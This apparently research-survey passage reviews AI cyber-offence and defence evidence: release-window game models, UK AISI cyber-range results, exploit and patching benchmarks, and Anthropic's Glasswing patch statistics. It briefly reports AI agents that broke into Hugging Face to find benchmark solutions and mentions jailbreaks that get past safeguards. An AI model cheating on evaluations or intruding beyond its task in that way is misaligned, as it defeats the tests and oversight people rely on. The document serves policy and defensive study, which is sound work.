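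Landolt and colleagues set the patching rate ρ at 0.11. They base this on figures from the security firm Edgescan, which put the software sector's mean time to fix a flaw at about 63 days, or nine rounds, and they treat that mean as the time to full coverage. But if systems install a patch at a steady rate and the average one takes nine rounds, the last takes about 18. ρ should then be nearer 0.06, and an exploit that is ready at shipping would do almost twice the damage. Actual patching times vary too much between kinds of software for any single value of ρ to represent them all.

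### Which way the assumptions push

Pre-release beats public release almost by construction. The defender gets the new model immediately under both, and making the attacker wait can hardly hurt the defender. Only the penalty for delay can reverse the ranking. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that penalty, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window is neither zero nor the whole game. The high share of draws in favour of pre-release is therefore good evidence that the result holds despite uncertainty about the success rates, but it doesn't show how large the penalty should be. If the penalty should be larger than they assumed, the best window is shorter than 24 weeks.

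Nobody measured the success rates either. Landolt and colleagues got them by using the language model GPT-5.1 to simulate a panel of five experts, including a malware reverse engineer and a compliance officer. The panel used benchmark results, system cards and the Zero Day Clock to estimate how often each model would complete each step. The five personas probably share GPT-5.1's mistakes, so the spread between their answers likely understates the uncertainty.

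One of the panel's five rates can be compared with an experiment. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per round of reverse-engineering a patch, whereas the model succeeded on 44% of the patches in Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test. That test left out much of a real attack, but its result suggests that the panel may have underrated attackers. Of the five rates, this one affects the game's outcome least. Patch testing and patch writing affect it most, and if the panel was too generous to defenders on those two, real defenders are further behind than the game suggests.

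The defender in the game can also see everything, including the attacker's progress on each flaw. It can therefore work on the most urgent flaw first and time its patches to help the attacker as little as possible. Real defenders can't do this, so the game understates the damage under every schedule. Landolt and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect which schedule is best, which seems right because the defender has the same advantage in all three. The game also favours the defender by assuming that patches always work. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't completely remove the flaw.

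Other simplifications favour a long window. The attacker cares only about doing damage and has no operating costs, so it attacks more than a real one would, which makes delaying it more valuable. The game also covers only one release and assumes that no rival publishes a comparable model during the window and nobody steals this one. It counts an attack delayed past round 48 as prevented. However, the limit to one release leaves out a benefit of giving defenders a head start, since a laboratory that always gave them its next model first could keep renewing the gap.

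Landolt and colleagues also limited their game to at most three flaws so that they could solve it, whereas Anthropic reported thousands. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats patching as a queue in which new flaws keep arriving and staff can fix only a limited number at a time. If flaws arrive faster than staff can deal with them, the backlog grows, and overloaded staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones. An AI model that is better at finding flaws would then do little to help defenders and might even slow them down.

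Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a field test of a head start for defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

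This agrees with the game in one respect, since a better model did let defenders reach flaws that attackers had not found. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the result isn't evidence of fewer attacks, and much of the fall in the share came from increased disclosures. Mosk compared firms with and without access during a restriction, so he could not estimate the effect of public release. He also could not see whether users installed the patches.

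### Who a restriction actually delays

The attacker in *The Oracle's Gambit* has to wait until the laboratory releases the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group can steal a model's weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model. Restriction delays such attackers only until one of these routes works.

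Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers can look for substitutes while the restriction lasts. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get, so the restriction holds back nearly all of them. The third group is the many maintainers and organisations that defend software but have not received the model. They can also look for substitutes, but often have less money and fewer ways to get them.

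In Commey's model, each sophisticated attacker and each excluded defender waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. Under these assumptions, he proves that a restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than excluded defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. In his illustrative baseline, the average wait is about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

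Commey then asks how much an immediate release would add to each group's expected capability by time t. If the model gives a group useful capability q, the addition is q × e^(−λt), where e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute by then. In one of his examples, both groups would find the model equally useful (q = 1), but attackers find substitutes slowly (λ = 0.2) and defenders quickly (λ = 1.5). After a year, release would have added 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability and only 0.22 to the defenders'. Withholding the model would therefore hold back attackers more than defenders, and the reverse would be true if the two groups swapped rates.

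The effect of release also depends on how much use each side gets out of the model. In another example, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds slightly more to attackers' capability than to defenders' because attackers get five times as much use out of the model. For opportunistic attackers with almost no chance of finding a substitute, release adds nearly the whole capability.

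Withholding therefore helps most when sophisticated attackers have no good substitute, when many opportunistic attackers would use a released model, and when the losses from release would be permanent. It does harm when the attackers who matter most already have something as good and the restriction mainly keeps tools from defenders. Even then, Commey allows that withholding is justified if the misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh the defensive work it stops.

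He also works out when a temporary head start does any good. The chosen defenders must finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the scheduled release. If defenders complete deployment at rate μ and attackers find substitutes at rate λ, the chance of this within a window of τ years is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With slow defenders (μ = 0.5), quick attackers (λ = 4) and a one-year window, the chance of success is about 11%, and a longer window could not raise it above one in nine. With Commey's baseline rates, where selected defenders need about five months on average, the 24-week window from *The Oracle's Gambit* succeeds about 58% of the time. A window that never closed would succeed about 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

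Commey ranks whole policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, with future ones counting for less. He compares permanent restriction, a head start for selected defenders, and immediate publication of the weights with or without removable safeguards. In the baseline case, the head start scores highest at −1.07, narrowly ahead of publishing the weights with safeguards at −1.11. Permanent restriction scores −1.46 and publication without safeguards −1.96. The best length for the head start is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is so close to the two-year limit he imposed.

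He then varied 13 inputs together across 2,048 combinations. Publishing with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and publishing without safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he picked and are not probabilities. Permanent restriction came first in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. The results are also of little use for judging a release like Fable 5's, because broad release in his model always means open weights. General release through a service, with safeguards that users can't remove, isn't one of his four policies.

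### Where the two models disagree

Landolt and colleagues consider how long attackers should have to wait for access to a model, while Commey considers whether they can use a substitute in the meantime. If no substitute exists, *The Oracle's Gambit* is the better guide, since it follows each flaw through patching and includes the danger that a patch reveals how to attack. Once substitutes appear, the gap it models between defenders and attackers closes regardless of the laboratory's schedule. Commey cites a July estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so a window of five and a half months might outlast the advantage it is supposed to protect.

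The papers also differ on who counts as a defender. Landolt and colleagues have one defender, who receives the model and patches everything, so a longer window never leaves anyone unprotected. In Commey's model, the selected defenders cover only part of what needs protecting. Mosk's results suggest a partial remedy that neither model includes. After Glasswing began, outside researchers who had searched only the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws to those firms and about 2.5 times as many to other companies. The head start therefore freed some researchers to work on software that Mythos Preview had not reached, though with weaker tools.

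Neither paper gives a release date. A date would depend mainly on how fast attackers find substitutes and how fast selected defenders deploy protections. Commey uses illustrative values for these rates and wants release reviews to estimate them. Both papers imply that a laboratory should judge a head start by how much protection defenders have installed, because the full period can pass with few of them finished.

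They also give different reasons to distrust a laboratory's own choice of date. Landolt and colleagues worry that a laboratory will release too soon because it loses out by waiting. Commey has the same worry about open weights, because a developer can gain from wide adoption while other people suffer the misuse. But he adds that a laboratory selling restricted access can profit from the restriction, and may keep it after it has stopped protecting anyone.

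## Tests of attack and defence ability, and what parity would mean

Landolt and colleagues had to estimate how often a model completes each step of an attack or a repair. Controlled tests measure some of those steps directly, but they cover attack much better than defence. Only one of the about fifteen cyber benchmarks Epoch AI collected in June 2026 was explicitly about defence, and it tested whether models could write rules for detecting intrusions. The tests therefore provide good evidence that attack ability has grown quickly. It is harder to tell whether defenders are keeping up, partly because "keeping up" can mean four different things.

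### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. A model starts with network access and must reach a goal without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. The completions below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* and Epoch AI.

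| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, version given to Glasswing partners | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to show a real difference between 3 completions and 2, and even the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The average number of steps completed is a finer measure. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so a human attacker could already have left about half the work to Opus 4.6. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos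 5 later came close to completing all of The Last Ones. The range is therefore now of little use for comparing the strongest models.

Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. From its first tests, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest range, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection (software that blocks suspicious activity on each machine). A model had to recover a scrambled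 form of an administrator's password to succeed. AISI didn't plant a way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal, and that AISI expected no public model to reach it in 2026.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

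Several features of the setup helped the models. A misconfigured router let them reach internal servers from the start, although they had no login details. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login details harder to steal, and the systems had no patches from September 2026 or later. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human steering them.

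Most importantly, Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, and neither humans nor AI responded to the attack. The NCSC therefore doesn't regard the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

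The security firm Irregular tested evasion separately, and the results suggest that a watchful team would make a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on short network-attack tasks rose to 100%, from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on vulnerability research and exploitation to 100%, from 85%. Its evasion score barely changed, rising from 51% to 52%, though succeeding at half of the attempts is still a lot.

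Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a suite of real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two organisations used different targets, and the router error and missing protections made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended.

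Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, also improved on its predecessor. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The same table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but each laboratory's score comes from its own set of tasks, so the figures don't show that Mythos 5.2 is ahead. Comparing it with Anthropic's earlier models is more useful. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview, so if Anthropic's tasks stayed about as hard, the success rate more than doubled between April and November.

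### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Two benchmarks give the model a description of a known flaw, so they test exploitation rather than discovery. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, with the standard protections on. It gives partial credit across a scale of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, with standard protections off, and gives credit only for running such code. Its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so a score of about 65% would be close to perfect. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports ExploitGym scores of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's estimate, those scores are about three-fifths and two-fifths of what is achievable.

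GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorisation may not explain the whole fall, since the newer flaws may also be harder, but the fall is a good reason not to treat 100% as complete mastery. Models can also raise their scores by cheating. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July as looking for benchmark solutions, and it therefore treats actions outside the intended task as a problem for the whole method.

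The flaws in Anthropic's Firefox test, where Mythos Preview far outperformed Opus 4.6, were also already known. To see whether such a jump was general, Epoch AI combined its benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

This partly answers the sceptics who thought GPT-5.5 was just as good. Some had compared it with the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about equal. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would hardly have shown. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that recent gains follow long-term trends and that there was no sudden jump. But its example is a forecast of scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary software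 engineering and so is weak evidence about exploits.

The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve, so it looked at real software. High- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could the great deal of extra searching that Project Glasswing paid for. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

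Results from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, support this doubt, although curl is an unusually hard case. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they got Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

The security firm XBOW was more impressed, finding that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code. But XBOW told customers that giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This helps maintainers, who have to check every report, but it's a smaller change than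 the one in exploitation.

If Epoch AI is right, restricting a model like Mythos Preview limits building exploits more than it limits finding flaws. Defenders without access can still find many flaws using public models, but they are less able to prove that a flaw is serious, which often requires a working exploit.

### Tests of defence

A test of patching has to check more than a test of exploitation, because an exploit only has to work once. A patch must stop the attack, keep the software working, and still protect it when an attacker tries a slightly different approach.

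DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an early large test, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. DARPA reported that the finalists' automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

*BountyBench* (2025) scored detection, exploitation and patching on the same real systems. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running the model o3, patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%. Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The patching scores don't cover the work of finding a flaw, because the task starts with one that somebody has already found. The agents completed $69,508 worth of patching but only $9,700 worth of detection, based on the rewards companies pay for such work. These models are much older than Mythos Preview, which improved most at exploitation, so the gap between patching and exploitation may have closed since.

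A newer benchmark, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), tests whether an agent can both find and fix weaknesses. The agent gets a whole code repository and a description of the threats it faces, but isn't told what kind of weakness is present, where it is, or how many places need fixing. The benchmark has 250 tasks in eight programming languages, and a patch passes only if it blocks the exploit and preserves the original functions. No agent tested was best across all languages or all types of weakness, so a developer that tested patching in one language could get a misleading impression of its model.

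The AI company Turing uses similarly strict rules on 200 tasks that mix patching, exploitation and investigation. The best of six configurations, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 31.5% of the tasks on average, and 72 tasks were not solved by any configuration. Agents often recognised the problem but failed to meet all the requirements. Turing designed and ran the test itself, and the single score doesn't separate attack from defence, so the test mainly shows how much a result depends on what counts as completing a task.

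*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* comes closer to a contest between attackers and defenders. It tests agents on paired exploit and repair tasks for 209 disclosed memory-safety flaws, and on cryptographic challenges. A separate collection includes flaws that were still secret and unpatched during the test, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. After a defender submits a repair, the test checks whether further attacks succeed.

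None of these benchmarks tests whether a defender can stop an attacker who is already inside a network. Anthropic had earlier entered Claude in competitions where it defended networks against human attackers who could adapt, but according to *COHORT* (2026), most defensive agents work in abstract simulators or follow fixed playbooks.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports an April trial of AI against AI. AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without defenders, depending on the scenario, and 0–55% of the time with AI defenders on the network. In a military intelligence scenario, a defender running on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In an enterprise scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed to break in and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

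The result is encouraging for defenders, and it means that scores from undefended ranges can greatly overstate what an attacker would achieve against a monitored network. But the defenders' success depended heavily on monitoring, and every attacker who moved between machines used login credentials to do so. An organisation that doesn't keep login records would give an AI defender much less information. The trial also predates the Astra models, so a more relevant test now would be Zero Energy with a defender as capable as the attacker.

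### Four meanings of defensive parity

A developer that promised to wait for parity would have to define it. Parity could mean equal access, equal task scores, equal speed or equal outcomes. Each would need different evidence, and defenders could still lose after achieving any one of them.

Equal access means that defenders can get as much help from a model as attackers can. One way to measure it is the share of advanced security requests that the model completes for each side. OpenAI tested this for legitimate users with prompts about building exploit chains, bypassing logins and similar work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% for defenders with Daybreak Blue access. An attacker using a jailbreak or a model without safeguards might get help with nearly all of them, so a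 defender with only Daybreak Blue access would be far from parity on these tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates.

Giving everyone GPT-5.6-Cyber would equalise access, but a hospital with no staff free to act on the model's findings would gain little. Landolt and colleagues modelled a race between attackers and defenders in which giving both sides Mythos Preview increased the attacker's lead.

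Comparing exploit and patch success on the same flaws, as BountyBench does, can show whether attack and defence task scores are equal. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, the defender has a 90% chance of patching each one, and the attacker has a 90% chance of exploiting each one left unpatched. The chance that a given flaw lets the attacker in is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker gets in through at least one of them is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%.

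The defender can lose even with a much better score. With Codex CLI's scores of 90% for patching and 47.5% for exploitation, the attacker still gets in about 62% of the time. These figures aren't forecasts, because real flaws aren't independent and attackers won't know about all of them, but they illustrate why a score per flaw is a poor guide to the safety of a program with many flaws. A better measure would be the share of programs left with no exploitable flaw after repair.

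Attack and defence are equally fast if, once someone discovers a flaw, getting the patch onto, say, 90% of affected machines takes as long as building a working exploit. Xiao and colleagues' first Firefox exploit took far less time than an update typically needs to reach most machines. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a fall in the average time from disclosure to exploitation, from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026, but that average comes from the Zero Day Clock, which leaves out flaws that nobody exploited.

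Suppose attackers take seven days to build an exploit and defenders take seven days to patch 90% of machines. If the software runs on 10,000 machines, 1,000 are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready. Attackers who found the flaw a month before defenders did would also have had weeks to exploit it, however quickly defenders then worked.

Speed also matters after a break-in, because defenders need to notice and remove the attacker before it reaches its goal. An attack that began at 6 p.m. and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy would finish at about 9.25 the next morning, when a security team that works office hours is just starting. Diario TI reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack at that speed would finish before midnight.

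Equal outcomes are closest to what people care about. The measure compares the number of successful attacks, and the damage they do, before and after release. Mosk provides a limited example, finding that the number of exploited flaws at Glasswing firms did not change.

The total has to count successful attacks, because these can increase greatly even if the success rate stays the same. If 1% of attacks succeed both before and after release, but attacks rise from 10,000 to 100,000, successful attacks rise from 100 to 1,000. Some people can also be worse off when the total doesn't change. Suppose there are 100 serious intrusions a year before and after release, but the number at hospitals and utilities rises from 5 to 30 while large technology firms suffer fewer. The people who depend on those hospitals would be worse off.

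Outcome data also arrive too late to justify the first general release, because most of the attacks that would be evidence against it could happen only afterwards. Before release, speed is probably the most useful of the four, provided that the defender's time is measured until machines have the patch and results for slow sectors are reported separately.

### Hospitals and water utilities

A model's patching score doesn't measure how long a hospital or utility will take to install the patch. IAPS, a think tank, cites a survey of 150 organisations that run operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. Only 15% patched those systems at least monthly. Nearly half named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle, and nearly half named concern about downtime. Some older equipment no longer gets patches, so a flaw that a model finds in it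 may remain until somebody replaces the equipment.

Tests on source code also miss flaws that exist only in one organisation's setup. XBOW found that access to a running system was often more useful than access to its code, because many flaws come from settings or from the way safe components fit together. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used models to search a staging copy of their own research platform for misconfigurations, and they found and fixed several real ones. A hospital could benefit from the same exercise, but many hospitals lack the engineering and security teams that AISI had to run it.

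The ranges resemble these places only loosely. Zero Energy has no real users, cloud services or accumulated old equipment, and old equipment could make a real network much easier to attack. Cooling Tower is closer to a water utility, but the earlier Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so its failure there was no evidence that the industrial part was secure. The newer version's three successes don't measure the risk to any particular plant, because plants differ in their equipment, internet connections and the number of people monitoring them.

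Ranges also leave out the disruption that defence can cause. An AI defender can protect a simulated network by disconnecting a compromised machine. In a real hospital, a compromised machine may hold the records of patients in surgery, and at a water utility it may control a pump, so someone has to know whether it is safe to disconnect.

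## Records of how fast vulnerabilities get patched

Anthropic publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software, those it has reported to maintainers and those the maintainers have fixed. These totals are the most detailed public record of what defenders did with the head start, and they show that far fewer vulnerabilities have been fixed than found. They don't cover whether organizations such as hospitals and utilities have installed the patches, and the evidence on that is much thinner.

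### From candidate to patch

By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked candidates that were real flaws | 1,587 |
| Checked candidates that were real and high or critical | 1,094 |
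| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The last two rows aren't a subset of the rows above, because some maintainers had asked to be sent unchecked reports. Anthropic estimated that 175 of these were high or critical severity.

Some of the delay came before maintainers were told about a flaw, because one of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, first had to reproduce it, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed high or critical flaws. If the unchecked candidates were confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones, the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

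In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes totals of 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to 281 projects and 97 patched. The patch rate varies widely depending on which flaws are counted. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them (75 of 530), 6% of all reported flaws (97 of 1,596), and 0.4% of everything the model had flagged (97 of 23,019). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, used the 6% and 0.4% figures.

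The 14% figure is the fairest measure of the maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The 0.4% figure is unfairly low, because most of the candidates were unchecked and many were minor. But 14% is too high to use for a release decision, because an attacker with the same model could also find the serious flaws that Anthropic hadn't reported yet. Patches for 75 of an estimated 3,900 serious flaws come to about 2%, and the estimate doesn't include flaws the model would find in code that nobody had scanned.

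By November the totals had grown a lot. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November gives the figures in the right-hand column:

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

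The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, the patched total rose by just over three a day, while the reported total rose by about 21 a day. The pace of patching didn't change much. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, which implies three to four a day both before and after then. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, although many of the reports probably don't need a security patch.

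### Why the count is low

In May Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90-day disclosure period. Some had probably fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic would miss those fixes unless it found them by scanning the code. The reports were also adding work for maintainers who already had too much.

The first explanation was reasonable in May but no longer holds, because the 90 days had run out by late August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches in the November total were for the 1,596 early reports, only 39% of those reports would have led to a patch. The true share must be lower, because some patches were for later reports. Duplicates in the May count and unnoticed fixes could raise the figure somewhat, but most of the early reports still seem to have gone more than five months without a patch.

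Anthropic also said in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover patched flaws, so it leaves out the 455 that were still open. A better measure would be the share of reports patched within 30, 60 and 90 days.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic undercounts. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" that he didn't understand. He was puzzled that almost none of the dangerous flaws had patches, and he objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without releasing details. His complaint was fair at the time, because the security company VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings when Anthropic was claiming 88 advisories.

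Anthropic has since published more, but the two records still don't match. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed flaws in the November ledger, 15 more than in September, while the dashboard total rose by about 208. Some gap is expected, because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. The ledger count is almost certainly too low as a total, since VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. But nobody outside the company can confirm the dashboard's total of 629. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Anthropic had not responded to its questions by publication.

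The number of reports is also an unreliable denominator. By November, security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

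Reports that nobody has checked vary even more. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, describes a batch of 45 reports from Anthropic. His team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

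That is a poor result for a security scanner, but it doesn't necessarily mean that serious reports are equally unreliable. The model had rated 44 of the 45 as low, and curl is unusually well audited. Anthropic had earlier tested 97 unchecked findings that were rated high or critical. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. A missing patch for a low-rated report is therefore weak evidence of danger, and a patch count that mixes severities can look bad even when the unpatched reports pose little danger.

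### Owners and volunteers

Companies that fix their own code have done much better. In a single release, Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April for flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

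Access to the model was only part of the reason. Mozilla had already built a system on its existing testing tools that removed duplicates, sorted the reports and tracked each bug until a fix shipped. More than 100 people contributed code. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, warning other teams that they may have to "reprioritize everything else" to do the same.

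Business customers using Claude Security made 2,100 patches in three weeks, or about 100 a day, around 30 times the open-source rate. Their model was weaker than Mythos Preview, so a better model can't explain the difference. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't state how many flaws those customers had found or how serious they were.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Cloudflare can assign its own engineers to the fixes without waiting for anyone outside the company to reply, but the figures don't show how many fixes they finished, which limits the case's use as an example of fast patching.

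Open-source projects often have nobody to assign to a fix. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Red Hat's enterprise Linux business, points out in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* that users of open-source software have no one to call and no agreed response time. Some critical projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, and others have no maintainers.

Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about 9 security reports a month to about 70. If reading, reproducing and answering one report takes half a day, the monthly work has grown from four and a half days to 35, which is more than one person's working month before anyone has written a patch. Bad reports take nearly as much time as good ones, because somebody has to read them to find out that they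 are bad. Stenberg adds that AI-written reports are almost always too long.

Some maintainers were therefore sensible to ask Anthropic to slow down, since each validated report starts a 90-day clock. But holding reports back leaves maintainers unaware of flaws that others may find, and it wastes work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

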